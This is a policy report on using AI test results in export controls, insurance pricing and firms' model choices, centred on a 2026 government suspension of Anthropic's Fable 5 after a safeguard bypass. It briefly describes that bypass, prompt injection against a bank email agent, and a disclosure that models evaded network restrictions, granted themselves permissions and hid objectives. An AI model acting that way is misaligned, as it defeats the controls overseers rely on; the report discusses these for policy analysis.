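Officials could use compute to choose which models to test and capability to decide which ones to control. This resembles AISI's practice of using less resource-intensive tests to decide when to run more intensive ones. The compute threshold can be low, since a developer whose model crosses it only has to have the model tested, not give up a sale.

Suppose BIS wants to test every model at least as capable as one that now takes 10^26 operations to train. A testing threshold of 10^25 would catch such models for about 2.1 years at the slower rate in the table and 1.3 years at the faster one. BIS would then have to lower the threshold again, so it would need authority to change it without waiting for Congress. It would also need to be able to test a model below the threshold when there is specific evidence of danger, because distillation could produce a capable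 model with little compute.

Acting on capability seems the best way to control weights and access, though it requires a testing body with enough money and a rule about what happens after a bad result. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI has about $15 million this year, while Britain's AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff.

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that CAISI already tests the leading models before release, but that the government has published no standard linking CAISI's findings to restrictions. The White House order of 2 June partly filled that gap with a secret cyber test, but it does not specify what the result means for foreign customers. Ten days later the government restricted two models by other means.

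### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its own staff, the American government, AISI and private testers had together spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards without finding a "universal jailbreak", a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden help.

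Amazon researchers then found a way to get Fable 5 to point out several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about this, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

In a letter on Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality right away, so it shut off both models for everyone.

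Commerce gave two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown. The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about those services, but that there is no precedent for applying this regulation to every foreigner in the world.

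The letter was also the first attempt to control a model itself, not just its weights or source code, and it treated API access as an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its authority.

Anthropic also disputed the evidence. It told customers that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration of how to exploit one of the flaws. Anthropic had set the safeguards to block some harmless requests as a safety margin, and it argued that the bypass had reached only that margin.

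Hoefer describes two ways to decide such a case. Under an incremental-risk approach, officials ask whether a model adds to what an adversary can already do. Anthropic argued on this basis. Under what he calls a capability-based approach, a sensitive ability is enough to justify controls, even if other models have it too. Hoefer thinks there is a serious argument for the second approach, because a government can't take back an ability once it has spread. This approach is also easier to administer, since officials have to assess only one model. But nearly every leading model has some sensitive ability, so it could lead to controls on almost all of them.

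Anthropic has the better argument about the flaws in the report. If a widely available Chinese model can find them, withholding Fable 5 doesn't keep them from China. But this doesn't show that the bypass was harmless, because the same technique might also have worked on harder flaws that only Fable 5 could find. The important question was how much further an attacker could go with it. Anthropic said the technique exposed no ability unique to its Mythos-class models, but the company was judging its own product, and the government didn't publish its evidence.

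The order may have had other reasons. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, though Anthropic says the government never raised this concern. He also mentions a security researcher who had seen the Amazon work and considered it ordinary defensive research.

One could defend the order as a temporary measure while officials found out how serious the problem was. If the bypass had been broad, attackers could have used it that weekend. Anthropic reasoned the same way about Opus 4, but its precautions imposed a fairly small burden, while Commerce's order took away a product that, by Anthropic's count, hundreds of millions of people could use. Requiring Anthropic to investigate and fix the bypass within days would have been far less burdensome.

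### How access came back

On 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that Mythos 5 had appropriate safeguards for "certain trusted partners" to use it. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give the model to a list of named organisations, their foreign employees or its own foreign employees. The letter didn't mention Fable 5. The government therefore restored the more dangerous version first, which made sense if it trusted the users. Officials were also considering who would have the model, so a capability score alone would not have been enough to make the decision.

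Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to a Reuters account of his letter, published in The Indian Express (2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick wrote publicly that his department had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026), but he didn't explain how anyone had measured that.

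Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It stops harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so the settlement also burdens users who had nothing to do with the dispute.

CAISI belongs to the same department that sent the letter, but it seems to have had little to do with the decision. Transformer reports that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, was briefed on the model's abilities and that his office seems to have tested it days before it went offline, but that these evaluations had little influence. Transformer attributes the outcome to competition among people close to the president, including his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and his former AI adviser David Sacks. Bessent and Wiles then pressed Commerce to help restore access. Transformer relies partly on unnamed sources, and private deliberations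 are easy to misreport, but Lutnick didn't cite any test result in his own explanations either.

CAISI's work may have mattered more to the decision to lift the controls than to the original order. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, though CAISI may have expressed this more cautiously. If Anthropic's summary is accurate, CAISI's evidence would hardly have supported the original order. Either officials acted before they had this finding, or they had it and gave it little weight. It could still have helped them justify lifting the controls, which would give the assessment some value even if it came too late to inform the order.

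### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI showed the government what GPT-5.6 could do before releasing it. On 26 June, the day Commerce eased the restrictions on Mythos 5, the company announced that it was releasing the model first to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. It had told the government who the partners were. It called this a short-term step towards wider availability in the following weeks, while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases. According to The Indian Express, Sam Altman accepted the need for extensive safety testing but disliked the idea of the government choosing his customers. The government later approved a wider release.

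OpenAI agreed to the staged release without an export-control letter forcing it to, in an arrangement that resembled the voluntary scheme in the 2 June order. But it was negotiating two weeks after Commerce had taken a competitor's newest models off the market, which probably made the request harder to refuse. A staged release also disrupted OpenAI less than a ban would have, because the company could plan for it and nobody lost a product they were already using.

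Officials had more time to learn about GPT-5.6 than they had taken with Fable 5, but it's unclear how much of that time they used. Transformer reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved in delaying and then approving the release. OpenAI's system card lists several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. Nobody outside the negotiations can tell which finding, if any, would have led the government to object to wider release. Future developers can therefore learn from this case that they need to talk to the administration early, but not what they must show.

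### What a licensing official needs to know

Export officials need to know how far an American model is ahead of what the target country already has. A dangerous model may not be worth controlling if China has an equally good one. CAISI's comparison of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones is the right kind of study for this purpose. Testers should give every model the same tasks, tools and budget, and include the best open-weight models.

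Open models recently trailed closed ones by four to seven months on AISI's cyber tests, so keeping a closed model from a rival may delay the rival by little more than that. Before they restrict access, officials should know what defenders plan to do with those months.

Uplift to a particular adversary matters more to export-control officials than uplift to the average user. Developers' biology studies measure how much a model helps novices, but a military intelligence service already has experts and tools, perhaps including stolen ones, so a model that helps amateurs a lot may help the service little. A model could also speed up experts' work but be too hard for amateurs to use. Testers could approximate the stronger adversary by having skilled attackers work with and without the model, though they would have to guess at the service's secret methods.

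Officials controlling access also have to judge how serious a bypass is. Anthropic's proposed scale, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, scores how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. These criteria would have helped in June, especially the first two, which cover what Commerce and Anthropic disagreed about. But the companies writing the scale have products at stake, so the government should have its own testers apply it and set the score at which it will act.

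Some of this evidence will have to be classified. Officials may know only through spying what a foreign service can do, and the details of a successful attack would help other attackers. But officials can hardly expect a company to fix a problem they won't describe, and a court can't review a control without knowing some of the reasons for it. A usable assessment would probably have a secret part, with the comparison to the adversary and the attack details, and a shorter part for the company. The shorter part would explain which ability caused concern, how the government tested it, and what change would lead it to lift the restriction. The letter Anthropic received on a Friday evening gave no specific account of the danger, and the company needed 18 days of talks to get both models back.

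## The view that insurers can turn findings into prices

An insurer that misjudges an AI system loses its own money, so it has a good reason to read test results closely. It can also act on them without a new law or a letter from the Commerce Department. If one company's AI agent fails less often than another's, the insurer can charge that company less.

An insurer can also adjust its price in response to small findings. The regulator in the earlier example could use a result only if it raised the estimated chance of danger past 10%. But if a test shows that a system fails a tenth more often than the insurer thought, the insurer can raise the premium by roughly a tenth. The client can then compare the cost of fixing the problem with the saving on its premium.

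At the end of the nineteenth century, fire insurers paid for the American laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, wants to do something similar for AI agents. Fortune (2025) reported at the company's launch that it would combine insurance, audits and certification.

The argument is limited because an insurer counts only the losses it would have to pay. Insurers therefore consider harm to outsiders, such as the hospital in the earlier example, only as far as liability law does. In the United States, a 1996 law shields websites from much of the liability for what their users post. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026, cites a Moody's Analytics analysis suggesting that AI companies may get less protection from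 that law because their models help create the content.

### From a test result to a premium

Underwriting means deciding whether to cover a client, on what terms and at what price. Underwriters start with the expected cost of claims, which is frequency (how many claims they expect in a year) times severity (the average size of a claim). They add a loading for the insurer's expenses, its profit and the capital it must hold in case of a bad year. If the loading takes up a share L of the premium, then:

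premium = frequency × severity / (1 − L)

The terms of the policy control how much the insurer can lose. An exclusion removes a kind of loss from the cover, a deductible leaves the first part of each loss with the client, and a limit caps what the insurer pays. Insurers also buy their own insurance, called reinsurance, to pass some of their losses to a larger company.

An underwriter can't get the frequency or severity of claims from a capability score. The score measures what a model can do when testers push it, while claims come from what a system does in one company's daily business. A weak model that can issue refunds may cause many more claims than a model that is excellent at hacking but only sorts email.

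Suppose a shop uses an AI agent that can issue refunds, and testers make 1,000 attempts to trick it into paying out money it shouldn't. It fails 20 times. To price a policy, the underwriter needs four more numbers, which are invented here:

| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 2% of attempts | The test |
| Real attempts per year | 2,000 | The shop's records |
| Failures that the shop's other checks miss | 25% | Past incidents |
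| Average loss per missed failure | $4,000 | Claims data |
| Loading | 40% of the premium | The insurer's accounts |

The shop can expect 2,000 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 10 losses a year, costing $40,000, so the premium is 40,000 / 0.6, or about $67,000. Halving the failure rate would save the shop about $33,000 a year in premiums. The test included only 1,000 attempts, so the true failure rate could easily be from 1.3% to 3.1%, which puts the premium between $43,000 and $103,000. Real fraudsters may also be better or worse than the testers, and a larger sample of the same test would not correct for that.

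Rare losses are harder to price. Suppose there is also a 1-in-200 chance each year that someone tricks the agent into leaking the shop's customer database, at a cost of $10 million. This adds $50,000 to the expected claims and raises the premium to $150,000. At 2,000 attempts a year, that is one leak per 400,000 attempts, so a test of 1,000 attempts would almost certainly not include one. Testers would need about 1.2 million attempts without a leak to be 95% confident that the rate was no higher than that. An insurer is more likely to limit what it pays. If it pays at most $2 million for a leak, the premium falls to about $83,000 and the shop bears the other $8 million.

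Capability still affects both the severity and the frequency of claims. A more capable agent with access to more systems can do more damage when it fails. Attackers with more capable AI make claims more frequent for every client with a computer network, including those that use no AI. For an insurer selling ordinary cyber cover, AISI's estimate of how fast AI hacking ability is growing may be more useful than any test of a client's own model.

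### Silent cover and exclusions

Most insurance for AI losses is unintended. It comes from "silent" policies, which neither mention nor exclude AI, so insurers may have to pay when an AI system causes an ordinary kind of damage. AIUC's report *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose co-authors include researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, describes the resulting exposure as largely unpriced. Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (2026) reports that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be in such policies, and the insurance broker Aon gives a similar figure. AIUC sells insurance that covers AI explicitly, and brokers gain when clients buy more cover. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) notes that some people in the industry consider these warnings overblown and part of a sales campaign. A finding about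 a model can't change the price of cover if insurers haven't priced the risk.

Insurers have mostly responded to AI by giving themselves the option to exclude it. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, insurers had asked for tools to handle the new risk. The first form, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation (National Law Review, *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*). CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and CG 35 08 applies to claims about a company's products and completed work.

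Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that by mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states. A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion, so this figure doesn't show how many clients have lost cover. AIG, for example, says it adopts the standard forms automatically. Other insurers have written broader exclusions, such as Berkley's "absolute" exclusion, which applies to any claim arising from anyone's use or development of AI. In November, Lucas (2026) reported in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that exclusions were spreading through both general liability policies and those that cover professional mistakes.

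Once these exclusions are in a policy, they apply regardless of test results, so a company whose agent passed thousands of tests loses the same cover as one that never ran any. Excluding the risk can be a sensible choice for an insurer if assessing it would cost more than the business is worth. But the forms are optional, so an insurer could drop the exclusion for a client with good evidence, which would make that evidence valuable to both.

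Clients and brokers may push insurers in that direction. In October 2026 Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's insurance brokerage, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step". Marsh will advise clients to avoid insurers that exclude it. Verisk, meanwhile, is considering further exclusions, including one for AI agents.

### Policies that depend on tests

Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. The German reinsurer Munich Re offers a policy against errors by AI models, with limits of up to $50 million. According to Hindustan Times, insurers often base AI policies on simulations that estimate how likely a system is to make errors. The article doesn't name these insurers, but the method suits Munich Re's policy because testers can measure an error rate directly.

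Armilla, a Canadian company, began by testing AI models and now sells insurance for them. The policy it launched in 2025 with insurers at Lloyd's of London pays when a model performs worse than it did in an initial assessment, so the test helps define the loss as well as price it. AgentInsured, an anonymous guide to the market, lists Armilla's limit as $25 million per client and the limit of Testudo, a British competitor, as $9.25 million. The guide also includes certification among the factors that underwriters consider.

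AIUC links testing to insurance cover most explicitly. Its standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 requirements for safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. The company consulted about 250 security and risk managers while writing it. Outside auditors check a vendor's documents once a year, and AIUC tests the agent every quarter. TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1*, an Italian report from September 2026, describes about 5,000 tests per agent, including attempts to talk the agent out of its rules, make it invent facts and extract confidential data. AI runs the tests and analyses the results, and people make the final judgement.

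An assessment's result can determine whether a vendor gets insurance. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, got a policy because it had the certificate, according to LRQA, an assurance company that works with AIUC. The result may also affect the price. Why You Should Join, a newsletter that promotes start-ups as employers, describes AIUC's insurance as "priced on the audit". This is weak evidence, and it doesn't show how much a lower failure rate saves.

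These tests measure how an agent fails at its job, whereas AISI and the developers test whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a bank. A biology result like the one that led Anthropic to add protections to Opus 4 would hardly affect the price of insuring a customer-service agent. It would matter a great deal in a policy for Anthropic itself, but insurers will not cover the largest risks.

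### Choosing the easiest test

Insurers compete for clients, and clients tend to prefer a test they can pass. Zeltser, a security executive, examines this problem in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which system to certify and which tools and data to include. The vendor also picks its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business.

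AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this with the credit-rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave many of them inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders answer that, unlike the rating agencies, they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. This is a good answer if AIUC pays a large share of the claims itself. If it passes most of them to other insurers, its income depends mainly on selling policies, and the other insurers need to check its tests.

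David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, has suggested another way for insurance to influence developers. If a company records a safety problem internally under September's voluntary accord, an insurer could in some circumstances use that record to deny cover to the company's directors. This would give directors a strong reason to fix known problems, but also a reason not to look for problems or write them down. An insurer that wants honest findings would have to promise cover to companies that report a problem and fix it promptly.

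### Why AI losses are hard to insure

Underwriters normally use past claims to estimate how often losses will happen and how large they will be, but few claims have involved AI. In a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher, one in five insurance professionals reported that clients had already had losses linked to AI, though the best-known cases have little in common. Criminals used deepfake video calls to steal about $25 million from the engineering company Arup. The solar company Wolf River Electric is suing Google for at least $110 million over false statements in its AI search summaries. A Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer over a discount its chatbot had invented. These cases don't help an underwriter estimate how often an agent with access to a bank account will send money to the wrong person.

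Even good records go out of date when companies change models. According to Bloomberg Law, some AI policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. This protects an insurer from paying for a model it never assessed, but it may leave a client without cover after a model update. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that agents' abilities seem to be growing faster than their reliability, which makes each incident more severe.

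Correlated losses are a more basic problem. Insurance works because most clients don't have accidents in the same year, but many companies build agents on the same few models. Suppose an insurer sells the policy with the $2 million limit to 1,000 shops, each with a 1-in-200 chance of a data leak. If the leaks are independent, the insurer can expect five a year, costing $10 million, and would see 15 or more less than once in 4,000 years. About $30 million in reserve would almost always be enough.

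If all 1,000 agents instead use the same model, and the leak would come from a flaw in an update, either every shop has a leak or none does. The expected cost is still $10 million a year, but a bad year costs $2 billion. If capital costs 8% a year, keeping $2 billion available costs $160 million a year, 16 times the expected claims. Reinsurance helps when the reinsurer's other risks are unrelated, but the reinsurer may also cover other insurers' policies that depend on the same model. A test of one shop's agent would give the same result in both situations.

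The largest losses would exceed the industry's capital. AIUC's report estimates that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion in direct damage, equal to the combined payout of 2,000 of Munich Re's largest policies. The report argues that insurers could offer limits in the billions by 2030 if they coordinate, but that would still cover only a small part of such a loss. George Lewin-Smith, the chief executive of Testudo, says the largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". According to EconoFact, OpenAI could not buy as much cover as it might need in 2025, and some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic, in the prospectus for its stock-market listing in October 2026, warned that the whole insurance industry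 might lack the "capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophic incident.

Losses that insurers won't cover fall partly on shareholders, and Anthropic uses some of its assessment findings to warn them in its prospectus. It discloses that its models have got around network restrictions and given themselves permissions they weren't granted. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models have also become better at hiding their objectives, so the company's ability to measure their alignment may decline. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes another warning, that the company may discover some capabilities only after release. These warnings don't include a failure rate or loss estimate that an investor could use in a valuation, and companies publish them partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Investors reportedly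 ordered six times as many shares as were available. They may have read the warnings and decided that the likely profits were worth the risk.

### State backing and compulsory cover

Some people in the industry want the American government to pay for losses above what private insurers can bear. One precedent is terrorism insurance. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many insurers began to exclude terrorism, and in 2002 Congress required them to offer the cover again, with the government sharing the largest losses. Another precedent is the Price-Anderson Act, first passed in 1957, which requires the operators of nuclear power plants to buy private insurance. The law now also makes all operators contribute if an accident costs more than one operator's policy covers, and it caps their liability.

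A government backstop for catastrophic losses would let private insurers price the smaller losses, for which they can collect data, without risking bankruptcy. But if it were free, it would subsidize the most dangerous activities. It would also remove insurers' reason to study rare catastrophes, which are the subject of dangerous-capability tests. The government could charge developers a fee that rises when a model crosses a capability threshold, so that capability assessments would directly affect price. But an official would have to set the fee without any loss history, and developers would lobby to lower it.

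Compulsory insurance addresses a different weakness. A company can't lose more than it owns, so it has little reason to buy cover for a disaster that would bankrupt it many times over. If developers had to buy insurance before releasing a model, an outside insurer would have to examine the risk and could lose money if it misjudged it. A legislature could also require more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities.

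The shortage of cover makes it hard to set a useful insurance requirement. If the law required $100 billion of insurance, no developer could buy it, and the rule would amount to a ban. If it required $50 million, developers could easily comply, but the policy would pay for very little of a $100 billion disaster. Compulsory cover would also bring many new customers to whichever insurer asked the fewest questions, unless the law set a common test.

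A shared pool on the nuclear model seems more promising, because each developer would have to help pay for the others' accidents and would want to know how good their safeguards were. Developers already complain that they can't tell whether their competitors' safeguards match their own. But a handful of companies could not easily raise $100 billion after an accident. They would also be reluctant to show one another their models, though an independent body could inspect all the members and tell them only whether each had met the pool's conditions.

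### What an underwriter needs

Underwriters need failure rates for the system a client uses, with its real instructions, tools and permissions. They also need to know how many tasks it performs and how much it can spend or delete before a person checks. Each rate should come with the number of attempts and the model version, and testers should measure it again after every major update. These measurements are closer to the security tests that corporate buyers use than to a developer's system card.

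Insurers also need records of incidents, including failures that somebody caught in time. In the refund example, these records would show the share of failures that other checks miss, which affects the premium as much as the test result does. Companies rarely volunteer such information, but an insurer can make reporting a condition of cover. The reports of serious incidents that developers must send to the EU's AI Office would also help if the Office published them without the companies' names.

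Finally, insurers need to know how likely their clients are to fail together. They can start by recording which model and provider each client depends on. Testers could also run the same attacks against several clients' agents. If two agents each fail on 2% of attacks and their failures are unrelated, both should fail on the same attack about 0.04% of the time. If both fail on the same 1.5% of attacks, most attacks that work on one also work on the other, and the insurer should treat the two clients almost as one risk.

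## The view that companies buying models are the neglected readers

The shop in the refund example had to choose an AI system before anyone could insure it. It also had to decide what the system could do without asking and which jobs to leave to people. Thousands of firms make choices like these every week and can revise them later, whereas a developer decides on a major release only a few times a year. A finding that helped all those firms choose slightly better could be worth more than one that occasionally delays a model.

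Buyers also control much of the harm a model can do. A model that drafts replies to customers can embarrass a company, but the same model with access to the company's bank account can lose its money. The buyer sets those permissions, often with little evidence about how the model would use them. Most published assessments of danger deal with weapons, hacking and loss of human control, which doesn't help a company decide whether to let a model issue refunds.

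Large buyers could influence developers too. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, surveyed 100 executives at large companies for the investment firm a16z. The companies each spent about $7 million a year on language models and expected to spend $11.6 million in 2026. The sample wasn't random, and a16z invests in OpenAI, so the figures probably describe keen adopters. But if customers of this size asked for evidence about safety, developers would have a reason to compete on it.

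### Buyers and deployers

A buyer chooses a model or a product that contains one. A downstream deployer builds something on a model and answers for what it does. A bank that builds its own email agent is both. If the bank buys a finished agent from a software company, the software company is the deployer, and the bank may not even know which model is inside. (EU law calls the company that builds the product a "downstream provider", and uses "deployer" for an organisation that uses the finished system.)

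The law gives deployers more information than it gives buyers. Annex XII of the EU AI Act lists the minimum information a model's developer must give companies that build on the model. The list includes the model's intended tasks, permitted uses, architecture, size, licence, and some information about its training data, but not test results.

The EU Code of Practice's *Model Documentation Form* marks who receives each item. Deployers get the intended uses, the input formats and the broad types of training data. Details of the training process and the amount of computation go only to the authorities, and only on request. The form has no field for test results, which the most advanced developers report to the AI Office under the Code's safety chapter.

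Deployers have a better chance of getting test results under the EU Code of Practice's *Transparency Chapter*. Developers that sign it promise to answer a deployer's requests for further information it needs to understand a model's capabilities and limitations, normally within 14 days. A bank building its own agent could therefore ask how often the model obeys instructions hidden in an email. The developer can still protect its trade secrets, and the chapter doesn't say it must run new tests. A bank that buys a finished agent would have to persuade its vendor to ask.

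Buyers outside these rules rely on what developers choose to publish. System cards, the documents that accompany a release, are the most detailed source, though much of their content concerns the developer's own thresholds. Suppliers also offer security attestations, which are outside auditors' reports on how the company protects customers' data. These can settle whether a bank may send its emails to the supplier, but the auditor doesn't test how the model behaves. Public rankings compare models on the same questions, but rarely on the ones that matter to the buyer.

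### How much developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41, partly because the test was harder, with 55 new questions and stricter versions of several old ones. But only seven companies submitted reports, down from 14, and some no longer disclosed things they had disclosed before.

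Twelve of the 13 developers published results on their models' capabilities, but only IBM and AI21 Labs published the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. None disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. Four tested for risks before release and published the results at release, and three reported how well their safeguards worked. Similarly, only about 3% of the scores in Evaluation Cards, an online database that collects reported scores from many sources, come with full documentation of how the tests were run.

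All 13 developers publish a log of changes to their models, which helps deployers. But six, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, had no published protocol for numbering and retiring versions. Their customers may learn that a model has changed without being sure which version they are using.

IBM scored 95, and the next two companies, Writer and AI21 Labs, also sell mainly to businesses. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google belong to a middle group that averaged 36. Yet 78% of the executives in a16z's survey said their companies used OpenAI's models in production, and 44% used Anthropic's. Limited disclosure evidently doesn't stop these customers from buying. In the same survey, 65% preferred established suppliers where available, citing trust, easier integration and simpler purchasing.

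The best evidence against calling buyers neglected is that they could ask for more information but mostly seem to buy anyway. Some may get the information privately. Others may value capability so highly that no likely disclosure would change their choice, so disclosure would be of little use to them. But many buyers have had trouble using the results that developers publish.

### How firms use benchmark results

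Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States for *More than Marketing?*, eight in research, eight in product work and three in policy. All of them used benchmarks to compare models. In research, a higher score could be enough to call a method better. In product and policy work, a low score could rule a model out, but a high score wasn't enough to get it approved. One software developer had "never seen someone launch or not launch" because of a benchmark. An engineer compared benchmark scores to body weight, which is useful for following one person from week to week but is a poor way to judge which of two people is healthier.

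This is a sensible way to use a general test. A model that does badly on it will probably do badly at the firm's own work, but one that does well may still do badly at that work. The benchmark is therefore valuable as a cheap way to shorten the list of models worth trying.

Hardy and colleagues held their interviews in September 2024, before most firms had AI agents, but later studies suggest the same. In *The Trust Paradox* (2026), eight computer science researchers relied mainly on colleagues' recommendations. Five also considered cost, and four used trial and error. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is a study of people who build agents, based on 20 interviews and a survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had a system in production or a pilot. About 75% of teams used no formal benchmark, and 74% relied mainly on people to check the agent's work. The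 researchers recruited largely through their own networks and events at Berkeley, so the sample probably over-represents well-informed teams.

Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed chose a model by trying the strongest ones on their own tasks. A firm can do this in a few days for little money, so it has little need for a published score of how accurately a model sorts invoices. It is harder for the firm to hire skilled attackers to test a model or find out whether the supplier is about to retire it. Published assessments could therefore help buyers most with security and the supplier's conduct.

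Many firms also test models badly. In a survey of 27 AI product companies for *AlphaEval* (2026), 63% had little confidence that a model update improved their product. About a quarter had no explicit criteria for judging an update, and 70% left testing to developers as a side task.

Economists have a standard account of markets where the seller knows the quality of the goods and the buyer doesn't, and *Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to AI. Sellers can signal quality through benchmarks and model cards, and buyers can screen for it by running their own tests, including attacks on the model. A signal is weak when the seller picks the test, so buyers who can do less testing themselves have more need of independent testers.

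The City of Amsterdam tried to solve the problem for its own staff. *From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026) describes interviews with 18 employees, from data scientists to policymakers. Even the technical staff did not know well-known benchmarks such as MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and could not tell what a score meant for their project. Some said that raw scores would tempt them to pick the top model and ignore others that were just as good for the job.

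Amsterdam built its own overview of more than 30 models, covering factual accuracy, honesty about what a model doesn't know, social bias, energy use, cost and openness about training data. No model was best at everything, and the better ones cost more and used more energy. The overview shows accuracy and honesty on a scale of one to five instead of as raw scores. According to the theory set out earlier, discarding detail can never help a reader who interprets it correctly, but the city's staff doubted that readers would. A simple rating that links to the exact score would suit both readers who can interpret raw scores and those who can't.

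Even within one organisation, people wanted different things. The city's advisory board rated inclusion highest, meaning that a model should treat people consistently whatever their background. The 429 users of the city's internal chatbot who answered a survey cared far more about quality and factual accuracy. An assessment that satisfied the people who chose the model could therefore leave out what mattered most to the people using it.

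### A bank chooses a model for its email

Finance is one of the most common settings for agents, at 44% of the deployed systems for which Pan and colleagues recorded a field. Suppose a bank wants an agent that reads customers' emails, looks up their accounts and replies. A criminal can plant an instruction in an email, such as an order to send him another customer's details. The model receives the bank's instructions and the email together as text, and it may obey the criminal's instruction.

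The bank gets 500,000 emails a year, and 500 of them contain planted instructions. It is choosing between two models. The costs in this example are invented. Before any security test, the bank assumes that each model would obey 3% of planted instructions.

| Yearly cost | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | $100,000 | $120,000 |
| Ordinary mistakes, at $4 each | $20,000 (1% of emails) | $30,000 (1.5% of emails) |
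| Planted instructions obeyed, at $2,000 each: the bank's assumption | $30,000 (3%) | $30,000 (3%) |
| **Total before a security test** | **$150,000** | **$180,000** |
| Planted instructions obeyed: the test result | $60,000 (6%) | $10,000 (1%) |
| **Total after a security test** | **$180,000** | **$160,000** |

The test leads the bank to choose Y instead of X, which saves it $20,000 a year. Models can differ this much in practice. CAISI found that agents running on a DeepSeek model were far more likely to follow planted instructions than agents on American models.

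A trial on the bank's own emails could also change the decision. If X mishandled 3% of them instead of the expected 1%, its cost before the security test would rise to $190,000, and Y would again be the better choice. A sample of 1,000 old emails is enough to tell these rates apart, since the bank would expect about 30 mistakes at 3% and 10 at 1%.

The bank should also ask how likely it is to lose the model. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 for 18 days in June 2026, after the Commerce Department's order. Answering 1,370 emails a day by hand, at ten minutes each and $40 an hour, would cost the bank about $9,100 a day, or $164,000 over 18 days. If a tested backup from another supplier costs $15,000 a year, it is worth having if the chance of such an interruption exceeds about 9% a year. A bank outside the United States might want the backup to be an open-weight model on its own computers,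 which nobody else could switch off. Most large companies already have alternatives. In a16z's survey, 81% were using or testing models from at least three families, mainly because different models suit different tasks.

Suppose a new study shows that Y gives beginners much more help with pathogens than X does. None of the costs in the table changes, so the finding has no value for this decision. It could matter indirectly if the government restricted Y, or if Y's developer tightened its safeguards so much that it refused harmless requests. A drug company would notice those refusals sooner than a bank would. Either buyer would learn more from the refusal rate on its own requests than from the pathogen study.

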